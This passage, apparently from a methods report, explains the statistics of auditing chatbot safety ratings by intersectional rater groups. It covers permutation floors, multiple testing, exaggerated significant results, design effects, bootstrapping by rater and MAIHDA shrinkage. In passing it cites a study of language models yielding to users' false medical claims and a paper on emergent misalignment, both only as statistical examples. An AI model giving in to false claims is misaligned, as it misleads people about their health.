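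The balance keeps main effects separate from one another but not from interactions. Suppose that on the improved panel, Black disabled raters of either gender call 30 points more replies unsafe than everyone else, and that gender makes no difference. The panel has three Black disabled raters, two women and one man. They raise the women's average by 10 points and the men's by 5, so the auditor sees a 5-point gender gap even though gender has no effect. JMP's *Plackett-Burman Designs*, a guide from a maker of statistical software, calls this partial confounding, meaning that main effects are partly mixed with interactions between two factors. With eleven factors, each main effect is mixed with parts of many such interactions, and Box and Bisgaard say that this has made some engineers reluctant to use these plans.

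With only three axes, all eight cells are filled, so the auditor could estimate every interaction and correct the gender gap. But the comparisons would again be between cells of one or two people, with four degrees of freedom left to estimate the noise. Engineers often rely on the assumption that only a few factors matter and that interactions are small. Box and Bisgaard call it risky to count on main effects alone, and an auditor who takes Crenshaw seriously has even less reason to do so.

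An engineer chooses the settings for each run and can repeat a run that looks strange, but no audit plan lets an auditor assign someone a race or a disability. The Black raters on a small panel may also be younger than the white raters, or from another part of the country, and the auditor can balance only the differences that somebody recorded.

### Shuffling the raters

A permutation test estimates how often a gap as large as the real one would appear if identities had nothing to do with the ratings. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, used one on 350 chatbot conversations that the same 104 American raters had all judged for safety. They left every rater's labels in place, shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters many times, and each time recalculated how closely the members of each group agreed with one another and with raters outside it. The p-value is the share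 of shuffles that give a more extreme result than the real data. The method suits rating panels because one person's labels tend to be similar, as do different people's labels for the same conversation. Many standard tests wrongly treat all of these labels as independent, whereas shuffling whole profiles among raters preserves both kinds of similarity.

With twelve raters, an auditor can list every way of assigning the identities instead of relying on random shuffles. The p-value is then the share of all assignments, including the real one, that produce a gap at least as large as the observed gap. If identity were irrelevant, the profile "Black disabled woman" could equally well belong to any of the twelve raters, so the chance that it would belong to the strictest one is 1/12, or 0.083. That is the smallest p-value possible for the only rater with that profile, so her result could not pass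 the usual 0.05 threshold even if she called all 100 replies unsafe and nobody else objected to any. Having the panel rate ten thousand replies would not lower this minimum, because it depends on the number of raters.

The floors for other comparisons on the panel, for a one-sided test, are as follows:

| Comparison | Raters | Possible assignments | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 6 and 6 | 924 | 0.001 |
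| Black and white raters | 4 and 8 | 495 | 0.002 |
| Disabled and non-disabled raters | 3 and 9 | 220 | 0.005 |
| Black women and everyone else | 2 and 10 | 66 | 0.015 |
| Disabled and non-disabled women | 2 and 4 | 15 | 0.067 |
| The Black disabled woman and everyone else | 1 and 11 | 12 | 0.083 |
| Black women and Black men | 2 and 2 | 6 | 0.167 |

These are best cases, in which every member of one group outranks everyone in the other. Even then, the comparison of disabled with non-disabled women cannot reach 0.05, though it would be a sensible choice for an auditor worried about condescension towards disabled people.

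In the row comparing Black women with everyone else, the floor of 1/66 is well below 0.05, but a significant result would not establish an effect of the combination of race and gender. If the two Black women were the two strictest raters, the reason could be that Black raters in general are strict, or that women are. To separate these explanations, the auditor would have to compare Black women with Black men, where the floor is 1/6, and with white women, where it is 1/15. Both floors are above 0.05, so on this panel a comparison can reach significance only by grouping people whom an intersectional audit needs to keep separate.

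An auditor can get smaller p-values from a t-test, which has no such floor. The test assumes that raters' individual tendencies follow a bell curve and vary equally in every cell, so a rater far enough from the others can produce a very small p-value. But the auditor can't check either assumption for a cell with one person in it, and any p-value below the permutation floor depends on them.

### Too many groups to test

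The table lists seven comparisons, but an auditor can make many more with the same panel. An auditor defines a group by choosing one of the two values on each axis or leaving that axis open. "Black women," for example, fixes race and gender and leaves disability open. Three options for each of k axes give 3ᵏ combinations. One of these leaves every axis open and describes the whole panel, so 3ᵏ − 1 groups remain: 26 for three axes, 80 for four and 242 for five.

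Each test at the 0.05 level has up to a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference. If the 26 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 74 percent. With 242 groups, the auditor could expect about twelve false alarms. The tests overlap because the same people appear in many groups, and the floors make some false alarms impossible on a small panel. But an auditor who searches enough groups for the most striking result will usually find one to report.

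Multiple testing also affects the burden-of-proof approach in the previous section. Himmelreich and colleagues say their formulas for the optimist and the pessimist ignore it. If a system exactly met the minimum standard in all 2,592 groups in their European example, and each group were large enough for the formula to work, the optimist would still wrongly declare about 130 of them below standard.

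The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, in which the auditor divides 0.05 by the number of tests. On the panel of twelve, the 26 group names yield only 19 different comparisons of a group with everyone else, because one group is empty, some names describe the same people (the only disabled man is also the only white disabled man), and comparing women with the rest is the same as comparing men with the rest. The corrected threshold is 0.05/19, or 0.0026. Only groups with at least four raters can produce a p-value below it, which excludes all of the cells and the three disabled raters taken together. The four Black raters could produce one only if they were the four strictest people on the panel.

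Prabhakaran and colleagues used a milder correction, Benjamini-Hochberg, which ranks the p-values and applies the strictest threshold to the smallest, to limit the share of false findings among those reported. They tested ten groups defined by race and gender, with between 4 and 16 raters each. Across three related measures of agreement, 13 of the 30 results were significant at the 0.05 level before correction and 2 after it. They judged some of the groups that combined race with age too small to assess. They did not examine deeper intersections, to reduce the risk of p-hacking, or running tests until one succeeds.

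The study reports corrected and uncorrected results side by side because statisticians disagree about how to handle exploratory work. Some think that researchers who are only looking for patterns shouldn't use p-values at all, while others think that strict corrections make researchers overlook important discoveries. The second concern is a good one for an auditor with a tiny panel, since no gap for disabled raters, however large, would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. It is better to name one or two comparisons before collecting any ratings, with a reason for each, and to label everything else as exploratory. This removes most of the need for correction, though it doesn't lower the smallest p-value each comparison can produce.

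### Why significant gaps are usually too large

Small samples also distort statistically significant results. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) describes two errors that such results can contain. In a Type S (sign) error, the estimate points in the wrong direction. In a Type M (magnitude) error, it exaggerates the size of the effect, and the paper calls the average factor of exaggeration the exaggeration ratio.

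Estimates are exaggerated because they normally have to be about two standard errors from zero to count as significant. The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary across repeats of the study. If the true effect is only one standard error, an accurate estimate fails the test, and only estimates at least about twice the true effect can pass. By Gelman and Carlin's figures, such a study has 17 percent power. At the customary 80 percent power, the exaggeration ratio is a harmless 1.12. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50 percent, which is close to the power Caine calculated for the average in-person CHI experiment. Below about 10 percent, wrong signs become common too.

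Their main example was a study of nearly 3,000 respondents, which found that the most attractive parents had daughters as their first child 56 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for other parents. The difference was statistically significant, with a standard error of 3.3 points. But earlier research on births had found that most such differences were around 1 point or less. If the true difference was 1 point, a significant result from this study would have the wrong sign 19 percent of the time and would overstate the difference eightfold on average. If it was 0.1 points, a significant result would be almost as likely to have the wrong sign as the right one. Even a large sample can be too small when the effect is small relative to the noise.

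By the same calculation, a panel of twelve would rarely detect even a substantial interaction. Suppose raters within a cell differ with a standard deviation of 10 points, and an auditor wants to estimate the interaction for the Black disabled woman, which is the gap between her result and what an additive model predicts from the other eleven raters. The standard error of that gap is about 15 points, which combines 10 points from her individual tendency with the uncertainty of the prediction. With five degrees of freedom, the gap must reach about 38 points to be significant. Suppose the true interaction is 10 points, a substantial difference in how a group sees a chatbot. By Gelman and Carlin's method, the auditor would have a 7 percent chance of a significant result. About one in six of those results would have the wrong sign, so the auditor would conclude that Black disabled women object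 less than the model predicts when in fact they object more. On average, a significant result would be about five times too large.

Such calculations depend on a guess about the true effect, and Gelman and Carlin insist that the guess must come from outside the study, because the study's own estimate is probably exaggerated. Auditors rarely have good outside evidence about a specific intersection. In 2014, Gelman and Carlin recommended the calculations both before and after data collection, but Gelman seems to have become less attached to them since. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, quotes him as seeing mainly "rhetorical value" in them and reports, with some surprise, that he would not use them in practice. But the objection concerns whether researchers should calculate the errors routinely. An auditor can see the danger without a precise guess, because if only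 gaps of 38 points or more can pass the test, any smaller true gap will be exaggerated whenever it passes.

### Tests that adapt to the size of the group

Several recent methods are meant to account for the limits of small groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual fixed threshold with a statistical test chosen according to the number of people available. Under the fixed threshold, a system is flagged if a group's rate of favorable decisions differs from everyone else's by more than a set amount, such as 10 or 20 points, whether the group has 10 people or 10,000.

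The auditor first counts favorable and unfavorable decisions inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor uses a standard large-sample test. Otherwise, the auditor uses a Bayesian test, which starts from the assumption that every combination of the four underlying proportions is equally likely. The auditor updates this assumption with the counts and draws many plausible values of the gap between the group and everyone else. If the interval containing the middle 95 percent of these values excludes zero, the auditor reports a violation.

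The difference is greatest for the smallest groups. In one test on American census records, a model predicted who had a high income, and the data contained two girls under 18 whose race was recorded as "Other." The large-sample formula put their gap between −20.4 and −19.2 points, which is far too precise for two people. The formula fails for the same reason as the margin of error for a group of one. The Bayesian interval ran from −19.0 to +48.8 points. For the twelve Asian and Pacific Islander men over 65, the Bayesian interval ran from −17.6 to +17.6. Bootstrapping, which draws repeated samples from the existing data, gave the same false precision for the two girls as the large-sample formula.

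The Bayesian test depends on its starting assumption when data are scarce. When Ferrara and colleagues based that assumption on the model's training data, at its weakest setting, the interval for the two girls became −24.0 to +1.4 points. The two girls contributed very little to either result.

They also worked out how much evidence a group needs before the test can detect a disadvantage. A group of ten needs at least six rejections if the model rejects 30 percent of the population, and at least nine if it rejects half. If the model rejects 90 percent, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected. A smaller group is in what they call the "no-power" zone, where no disparity can count as significant, however large. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara's doctoral thesis (2026), presents this as a cure for an "illusion of precision" in standard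 audits. It improves on a fixed threshold because an auditor can see in advance which groups are too small, but it doesn't protect the people in those groups any better.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) builds on this test to score and train models. It scores only the part of a gap that chance can't plausibly explain, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. A 20-point gap scores 5 if its interval runs from 5 to 35 points, but 0 if it runs from −10 to 50, because that interval includes zero. During training, a related rule pushes the model mainly to reduce gaps backed by strong evidence, and very little to reduce the rest.

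The rule helps keep a model from being trained to correct gaps that are only noise. In an experiment with German credit records, where almost no gap was statistically certain, the researchers trained models with and without the rule. As they increased the weight on fairness, the prediction error stayed at about 0.53 with the rule but rose to about 0.69 without it, the same error as giving every applicant a 50 percent chance. The researchers acknowledge that a real disparity in a small group can remain uncertified, in which case the method holds back the correction that would reduce it. This puts the burden of proof on the people who may be suffering the harm, as Himmelreich's optimist does.

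Both methods were designed for data in which a model makes one decision about each person, not for a rating panel, so a group of 100 means 100 people. If an auditor entered the Black disabled woman's 100 labels as 100 people and the other 1,100 labels as 1,100 people, all four counts would exceed 30 and the size-adaptive method would select the large-sample test. That test would put her 30-point gap between about 20 and 40 points and report a clear violation. The permutation test, which counts her as one person, gives the same ratings a p-value of 1/12.

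## Why more ratings do not make up for few raters

Each of the panel's twelve raters gave 100 of the 1,200 ratings, and a rater's strictness or leniency affects all 100. The ratings are therefore not independent evidence about groups. Collecting more ratings from the same twelve people would help only a little, and an auditor can calculate the size of the improvement.

### Two kinds of variation

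Suppose an auditor compares how often two groups of raters call replies unsafe. The groups have n₁ and n₂ members, and every rater labels the same number of replies. The variance of the gap between the groups' averages is

variance = (between-rater variance + within-rater variance / ratings per person) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

and its square root is the standard error. The between-rater variance is the square of the standard deviation between raters in the same group. The within-rater variance is how much one person's labels vary from reply to reply, partly because some replies are worse than others and partly because people are inconsistent. Aroyo, Díaz and colleagues, in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, checked 19 raters who had labeled some of the same chatbot conversations twice, four months apart. Eleven of them contradicted themselves at least ten times, and the least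 consistent did so 3,199 times.

Extra ratings average out each rater's inconsistency, which reduces the within-rater part of the formula. The between-rater part stays the same however many replies each person reads.

Take the panel's two Black women and the other ten raters. Assume that raters call 30 percent of replies unsafe on average and that the standard deviation between raters is 15 points. The between-rater variance is then 0.15², or 0.0225. A yes-or-no label with a 30 percent rate has a total variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which leaves 0.1875 within raters. With 100 ratings each, the variance of the gap is

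(0.0225 + 0.1875/100) × (1/2 + 1/10) = 0.0146

and the standard error is 12.1 points. The auditor could try to reduce it in several ways:

| Panel | Standard error of the gap, in points |
|---|---|
| As it is, with 100 ratings each | 12.1 |
| 1,000 ratings each | 11.7 |
| Unlimited ratings each | 11.6 |
| Unlimited raters who are not Black women | 11.0 |
| One more Black woman | 10.3 |

A third Black woman would help more than any number of extra ratings, and more than any number of extra raters from other groups.

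The assumed values are realistic. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, modeled the safety labels of 252 raters. Their estimates imply that raters called about 27 percent of conversations unsafe, with a standard deviation between raters of about 18 percentage points, which includes any differences between groups.

An auditor who treated all 1,200 ratings as independent would get a standard error of 3.5 points instead of 12.1, and would call any gap above 7 points significant. But a panel like this one would produce a gap that large more than half the time even if Black women in general judged the chatbot the same way as everyone else. Collecting more ratings from each rater makes this mistake worse. With 1,000 ratings from each rater, the auditor's standard error would shrink to 1.1 points and the rate of false alarms would rise to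 about 85 percent.

### What 1,200 ratings are worth

Survey statisticians describe the same problem with an effective sample size, the number of independent ratings that would give an equally precise average. They divide the number of ratings by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (ratings per person − 1) × correlation

The correlation measures how alike one person's ratings are. It equals the between-rater share of the total variance, here 0.0225/0.21, or 0.107. The design effect is then 1 + 99 × 0.107, or about 11.6, so the panel's 1,200 ratings are equivalent to about 103 independent ones. If each rater labeled 1,000 replies, the 12,000 ratings would be equivalent to 111. The limit for twelve raters is 112 independent ratings, a little over nine per person, however many replies each one labels.

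Even a weak correlation matters when the clusters are large. *Why LLMs Give In*, a 2026 study of language models that yield to users' false medical claims, applies the formula to items that share a medical question. It assumes a correlation of only 0.05, but with 48 items per question the design effect is 3.35, so the 480 items provide about as much information as 143 independent ones.

The same number of ratings is worth more when more people supply them. These are the results for 1,200 ratings, under the assumptions above:

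| Raters | Ratings each | Effective sample size | Standard error of a gap between two halves of the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100 | 103 | 9.0 points |
| 40 | 30 | 292 | 5.4 points |
| 120 | 10 | 611 | 3.7 points |
| 1,200 | 1 | 1,200 | 2.6 points |

### Significant results that disappear

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) found the same problem in real data when they repeated an earlier analysis of offensiveness ratings for Reddit comments. The dataset has 262 raters and about 13,000 ratings. When the model allowed for differences between comments but not between individual raters, 14 of the 16 demographic effects were significant, but none was significant when they gave each rater a separate baseline.

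The estimates hardly moved. For Black raters, the estimated difference was 0.18 points on a five-point scale before the change and 0.19 after. But the standard errors grew by a factor of about 3.6, much as the panel's standard error grows by a factor of 3.4 when the auditor counts people instead of ratings. The groups may well differ as the original analysis suggested, but 262 people were too few to establish it.

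A very small panel of raters can also fail to show which AI system is better. *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) audits a benchmark in which eight language models summed up the emotion of sentences in emojis. Three Bangla speakers scored every model on the same 290 sentences, which produced 6,960 ratings. A conventional test, which treats the sentences as the sample, found a significant difference in 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the raters as the sample, they found no significant differences.

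The three raters' average scores ranged from 2.86 to 4.35 out of 5, while the models' averages differed by only 0.34 points. The raters also disagreed about which models were good. Claude 3 Haiku ranked third with all three raters, first without one rater and last without another.

To see what would make the ranking reliable, Sadab and Sakhawat used generalizability theory, a method for separating the sources of variation in a set of scores. Their formula has this form:

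reliability = S / (S + D/raters + I/sentences + E/(raters × sentences))

S is the variance among the models' true scores, D is how much raters disagree about the models, I is how much the models' relative scores change from sentence to sentence, and E is the remaining noise. Reliability runs from 0 to 1, and researchers often aim for 0.8. This study reached 0.34. Only more raters can reduce D/raters, so with three raters, even an unlimited number of sentences would raise reliability to just 0.35. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that they would need 27 raters to reach 0.8.

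Even 27 raters may be too few. The calculation treats all the observed spread among the eight models as real, but the models' averages differed less than the raters' disagreements alone would typically produce. The usual estimate of the true spread would be zero, in which case no panel could rank the models reliably.

Replacing human raters with language models doesn't remove this limit. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) derives it for benchmarks that language models score, where only more judges, not more test items, can average out the judges' disagreements about the systems.

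### How many raters would be enough

An auditor can also use the variance formula to choose the size of a panel. For a gap between two groups of equal size, the calculation is

raters per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × V / gap²

where V is the first bracket of the variance formula, 0.0244 in this example. The 1.96 comes from the usual two-sided test at the 0.05 level, and the 0.84 from the aim of 80 percent power. To detect a gap of 10 points, the auditor needs about 39 raters per group, or 78 in all. The panel's two Black women and ten others would reveal a true gap of that size only about one time in eight.

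Detecting an interaction requires many more raters than detecting a single gap. To find out whether being a woman makes the same difference among Black raters as among white raters, the auditor subtracts the gender gap in one group from the gender gap in the other. The result combines the errors of four cells, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. Detecting a 10-point interaction requires about 77 raters in each cell, or 308 in all. If disability is added as a third axis, detecting a 10-point interaction among all three requires about 154 raters in each of eight cells, or 1,232 in all. A 5-point interaction between two axes requires about 1,228 raters, because halving an effect quadruples the number of raters needed.

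These numbers depend heavily on how much raters differ:

| Standard deviation between raters | Raters for a 10-point gap | Raters for a 10-point interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 38 (19 per group) | 152 (38 per cell) |
| 15 points | 78 (39 per group) | 308 (77 per cell) |
| 18 points | 108 (54 per group) | 432 (108 per cell) |

The number of ratings per person matters much less than the number of people. With 100 ratings from each rater, the auditor would need 39 people per group. Unlimited ratings would reduce that only to 36, and 10 ratings each would raise it to 65. A panel of 130 people giving 10 ratings each would therefore have the same power as a panel of 78 giving 100 each, with 1,300 ratings in total instead of 7,800. The larger panel is cheaper if ratings are the main expense, but not if recruitment is. An auditor who recruited at random would have to approach about 3,850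 people to find 77 members of a group that makes up 2 percent of the population.

All these calculations assume that raters vary equally within every group and that the auditor has a good estimate of that variation. They also assume that the raters from each group are a random sample of that group and judge independently. Recruiting all 39 disabled raters through one organization, for example, could reduce the effective number of raters below 39.

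The gap between the groups can also depend on which replies the auditor chose. Everyone on the panel reads the same 100 replies, so an unusually bad reply raises both groups' rates and has little effect on the gap. But if Black women object mainly to replies about policing, the gap will be larger when 30 of the replies are about policing than when 3 are. The results therefore apply only to replies like those in the audit. More ratings can help here if they cover a wider range of replies, though the auditor would still be learning about the same two Black women.

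### Resampling people instead of ratings

Bootstrapping gives auditors a way to estimate uncertainty without choosing values for the variances, provided that they resample the right thing. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, worked out what happens when a table of data has two sets of sampled things, such as raters and replies. For the panel of twelve, his formula gives

variance of the overall average = between-rater variance/12 + between-reply variance/100 + remaining variance/1,200

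If the auditor resamples individual ratings from the 1,200, the bootstrap in effect divides all three variances by about 1,200, so differences between raters count for about a hundredth of what they should. Owen calls this method "seriously misleading." In a dataset of more than 100 million Netflix film ratings, it would understate the contribution of differences between customers by a factor of about 646 and that of differences between films by a factor of about 56,200.

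In the pigeonhole bootstrap, the auditor instead draws twelve raters and, separately, 100 replies, both with replacement, and keeps the ratings that the drawn raters gave to the drawn replies. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) describes the same procedure for experiments in which people respond to words. If the draw includes a person twice and a word three times, that person's response to that word appears six times in the new sample. Owen cites a proof that no bootstrap gives exactly the right variance for such data, but in large tables the pigeonhole version overestimates it only slightly.

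Researchers take similar precautions with model-written text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) resamples whole clusters of related results, never single rows. For one set of 670 answers, the researchers no longer had the individual judgments needed for resampling, so they calculated the margin of error as if they had only 52 observations, one for each prompt.

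Bootstrapping by rater doesn't work well with a panel of twelve, and it can't add information about Black women the auditor never recruited. When the auditor draws twelve people with replacement, the Black disabled woman is missing from about 35 percent of the samples. Both Black women are missing from 11 percent, and in those samples the gap between Black women and everyone else can't be calculated. Drawing separately within each group would keep every group in every sample, but a cell with one rater would always return the same rater, so its result would appear to have no uncertainty from the choice of person. With two raters in a group, this method captures on average only half of the true variance between people.

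### Dividing a budget between items and raters

Several recent studies examine how to divide a fixed number of ratings between more items and more ratings per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated comparisons between two models, using distributions fitted to real ratings. They concluded that even 5 to 10 ratings per item were too few for many measures, although researchers commonly collect only 3 to 5. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 ratings per item to detect a difference in average error.

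Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) found in *Forest vs Tree* that 1,000 ratings or fewer in total could be enough on each of their five datasets, if researchers chose a suitable measure and usually collected more than 10 ratings per item. The best split between items and ratings per item depended on the measure. Researchers who compare models only against the majority label usually do better with many items and one or two ratings of each, but they need many ratings per item to compare the full range of opinion.

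*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) uses a restaurant to illustrate the choice between more raters and more ratings from each rater. A thousand people could each try one meal, or 20 people could try the same 50 meals. The second plan shows more about each dish, but an auditor who wanted to know how different groups of diners judge the restaurant would prefer the first, because it includes more people. If diners varied as much as the raters in this section's example, the 20 diners' thousand ratings would be equivalent to only about 160 independent ones.

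A panel of twelve does not meet the advice to collect more than 10 ratings per item, because both simulations treat the ratings of one item as unrelated to those of the next. Homan and colleagues say that this assumption would be valid if the ratings came from a large pool and each person rated at most one item. Collecting twelve ratings for each of 100 replies in that way would take 1,200 people.

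In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) removed this assumption. They built simulated comparisons from real ratings. Model A's labels followed the same pattern as the human reference labels, while model B's were slightly worse because the researchers had randomly altered some of them. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings a test needed to show that A was better.

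They drew the ratings in three ways. First, they drew items and raters separately and kept each rater's labels across all the items, as in the pigeonhole bootstrap. This requires every rater to have rated every item, as in DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people judged for safety. Second, they drew items and then chose raters afresh for each item, which does not preserve how strict each rater is across items. They used this method on DICES, on D3code, which has 4,554 items and 4,309 raters in 21 countries, and on a Stanford collection of about 108,000 social media comments labeled for toxicity. The Stanford raters had worked in batches of 20 comments, so for that dataset they also tried a third method, drawing whole batches and then comments and raters within each batch.

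These are the results for accuracy, which measures how often a model matches the majority label:

| Dataset | Share of B's labels altered | Ratings needed without tracking raters | Ratings needed with tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 30 percent | 5,000 (p = 0.019) | 5,000 (p = 0.045) |
| DICES | 20 percent | 25,000 | More than 50,000 |
| Stanford comments | 30 percent | 500 | 2,500 |
| Stanford comments | 20 percent | 1,000 | 5,000 |

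Tracking the raters did not change the verdict in the first row, but it more than doubled the p-value. When the difference between the models was smaller, tracking changed the verdict too. At 20 percent, the test on DICES never reached significance with tracking, even at 50,000 ratings, the largest total tested. The increases for the Stanford comments are approximate because the researchers tested only nine totals, such as 500, 1,000 and 2,500. Tracking also raised the best number of ratings per item for some measures. For average error on DICES, it rose from 40 to 100.

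These studies compare models, not groups of raters, and Pandita and colleagues leave demographic groups to future work, so an auditor can't use a figure such as 1,000 ratings as a target for a group comparison. Auditors still need to track raters, and the need is probably greater when they compare groups. When the same people score two models, a strict rater lowers both scores, so much of the strictness cancels out. When an auditor compares Black women with other raters, the two groups consist of different people. One Black woman's strictness then lowers only her own group's score, and only the judgments of other Black women can offset it.

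## Estimating small groups by borrowing from larger ones

An auditor who can't recruit more Black disabled women can still use the other raters to improve the estimate for that cell. The one woman's average is unbiased but very noisy. An additive model gives a steadier prediction because it uses all twelve raters, but it leaves out anything particular to being a Black disabled woman. Partial pooling, also called shrinkage, takes a weighted average of the two and gives the cell's own data more weight when the cell has more raters.

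The auditor first fits the additive model and then measures how far each cell's average departs from the model's prediction. The last step is to keep only part of each departure and add it to the prediction. The share to keep is

weight = t² / (t² + s²/n)

where t² is the variance of interactions across cells, s² is the variance of one rater's average and n is the number of raters in the cell. A departure gets more weight if real interactions tend to be large, and less if raters in the same cell differ a lot or there are few of them.

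Suppose that t is 5 points and that raters vary as much as in the earlier calculations, so that s² is 0.024375. The weight is then 0.09 for a cell with one rater, 0.17 for two and 0.80 for 39. If the model predicts that Black disabled women will call 40 percent of the replies unsafe, and the only one on the panel calls 60 percent unsafe, the estimate for her cell is 40 + 0.09 × 20, or about 42 percent. The auditor treats the other 18 points as probable noise. The three white non-disabled men get a weight of 0.24, so the same difference from the model's prediction would move their estimate about two and a half times as far.

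The weight of 0.09 understates how much the estimate depends on her, because her ratings also affect the additive prediction. The panel has only four Black raters and three disabled ones, and slightly more than half of any change in her result passes into the prediction for her cell. If the model predicted 40 percent with her ratings included, it would have predicted only about 16 percent from the other eleven raters alone. The estimate is therefore much less certain than it looks. Even if the auditor knew t and s exactly, the estimate's 95 percent interval would run from about 18 to 65 percent. Without pooling, the interval for her own average would run from about 29 to 91 percent.

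### Where the size of interactions comes from

The auditor doesn't know t and has only three degrees of freedom for estimating it, because the panel has seven filled cells and the additive model uses four parameters. Even if individual raters added no noise, an estimate of 5 points would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 to 19 points. But in the cells with one rater, personal differences alone would typically produce departures of more than 10 points.

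One common way to estimate t is to subtract the expected noise from the observed spread of the departures. If nothing is left, the estimate is zero, the auditor keeps none of the departures, and partial pooling turns into a plain additive model. In a Bayesian analysis, the auditor instead begins with a prior, a statement of which values of t are plausible before seeing the ratings. With three degrees of freedom, the prior decides much of the answer. The table holds the additive prediction at 40 percent and the cell's own average at 60 percent:

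| Assumed t, in points | Estimate with one rater | Estimate with 39 raters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 percent | 48 percent |
| 5 | 42 percent | 56 percent |
| 10 | 46 percent | 59 percent |
| 20 | 52 percent | 60 percent |

With 39 raters, the estimates for 5, 10 and 20 points are close together. With one rater, two auditors with the same ratings but different views about interactions could report 40 and 52 percent. The panel has no Black disabled men, so n and the weight are both zero for that group. The method still produces an estimate for them, which is the additive prediction.

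### MAIHDA

Epidemiologists use partial pooling to describe health across many cells at once. Their method has an unwieldy name, multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy, usually shortened to MAIHDA. The sociologist Clare Evans proposed the intersectional version in 2015. In the tutorial by Evans and colleagues, the researcher fits two models. In the first, the outcome for person i in cell j is

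yᵢⱼ = β₀ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where β₀ is the overall average, uⱼ is the cell's distance from that average and eᵢⱼ is the person's distance from the average of their own cell. The model assumes that the u's and the e's follow bell curves with variances σᵤ² and σₑ². The second model adds the effects of the axes:

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁x₁ⱼ + … + βₚxₚⱼ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Each x is 1 if the cell has a given characteristic, such as being Black, and 0 if it doesn't. The cell's interaction is uⱼ, and σᵤ² is t² in the weight formula. MAIHDA normally has one outcome per person, so an auditor with 100 labels from each rater would use the rater's average as y. σₑ² is then s². Entering all 1,200 labels as separate people would repeat the mistake of counting ratings instead of raters.

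Two summary figures come from the variances. The variance partition coefficient is the share of all variation that lies between cells:

VPC = σᵤ² / (σᵤ² + σₑ²)

The proportional change in variance, or PCV, is the percentage by which σᵤ² falls from the first model to the second. It measures how much of the variance between cells the additive effects explain. In the tutorial's simulated data on blood sugar, the VPC was 9.4 percent in the first model and 0.9 percent in the second, and the PCV was 91.4 percent. Additive effects therefore accounted for most of the variance between the 384 cells, and interactions for the remaining 8.6 percent.

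For a cell with one person, the VPC and the weight have the same formula. When the additive effects are in the model and t is 5 points, the VPC for the panel of twelve is 9 percent, so the auditor keeps 9 percent of the Black disabled woman's departure.

A low VPC can coexist with large inequalities if individuals vary a lot for other reasons. In a study of birth weights described by Evans and colleagues, the cells accounted for only 2.9 percent of the variation among single births, but the predicted averages for the highest and lowest cells differed by 388 grams, which matters clinically. The "discriminatory accuracy" in the method's name refers to how well a person's cell predicts that person's outcome. The VPC indicates this, and a low value is a reason not to treat all members of a group as high-risk.

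A conventional regression with every interaction among the tutorial's five axes needs 384 coefficients, while the second MAIHDA model needs 13 coefficients and one variance for the interactions. Shrinkage also narrows the range of the estimates. In the tutorial, the raw cell averages ran from 23.5 to 53.8 and the pooled ones from 34.2 to 48.1. Because shrinkage moderates extreme results from small cells, Evans and colleagues say it partly relieves the problem of multiple testing. They cite *Using Shrinkage in Multilevel Models to Understand Intersectionality*, a 2019 simulation study by Bell, Holman and Jones.

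They also warn that MAIHDA "does not entirely avoid the small N problem." The model pulls interactions in small cells towards zero, so a real one may go undetected. One unusual cell among hundreds barely affects the VPC or the PCV, so researchers should also look at the cells individually. Evans and colleagues also advise checking whether the smallest cells all belong to one minority, since the model will then give that minority the most conservative estimates. The training guide *Multilevel models to study intersectionality* likewise says that estimates for cells that are too small fall back towards what the additive effects predict.

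Researchers disagree about how many people each cell needs. Humbert (2024), in *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy*, found few guidelines, with suggested minimums ranging from about 5 to 50. Some of the researchers she cites accept a few smaller cells because shrinkage limits the resulting error. Her own data came from a survey of gender-based violence with more than 42,000 respondents at European research organizations. Crossing eight characteristics gave 5,760 possible cells, of which 1,127 had anyone in them, and only 61 percent of those had more than one person. The other 440 or so had one person each, like the Black disabled woman's cell on the panel.

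Some researchers avoid very small cells by merging categories. *Intersectional inequality in general and central obesity*, a study of British health data, aimed for at least ten people per cell and merged smaller categories, for example by counting Indian participants as Asian. Merging makes each estimate more reliable but brings back the averaging that an intersectional analysis is supposed to undo. *Challenging Data Aggregation Practices* (2025), which applied MAIHDA to physics students in the United States, suggests how much this averaging can hide. Of 19 Asian subgroups, 11 had at least a 95 percent probability of differing from the pan-Asian average on a test before the course, and 15 did on the test afterwards. The pan-Asian figures came from students tested before 2022 and the subgroup figures from later students, so changes over time may explain part of the gap. But the subgroups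 also differed from one another, and the intervals for the lowest and highest did not overlap on either test, which shows that shrinkage doesn't erase differences when the data support them strongly enough.

### A simulation with 192 cells

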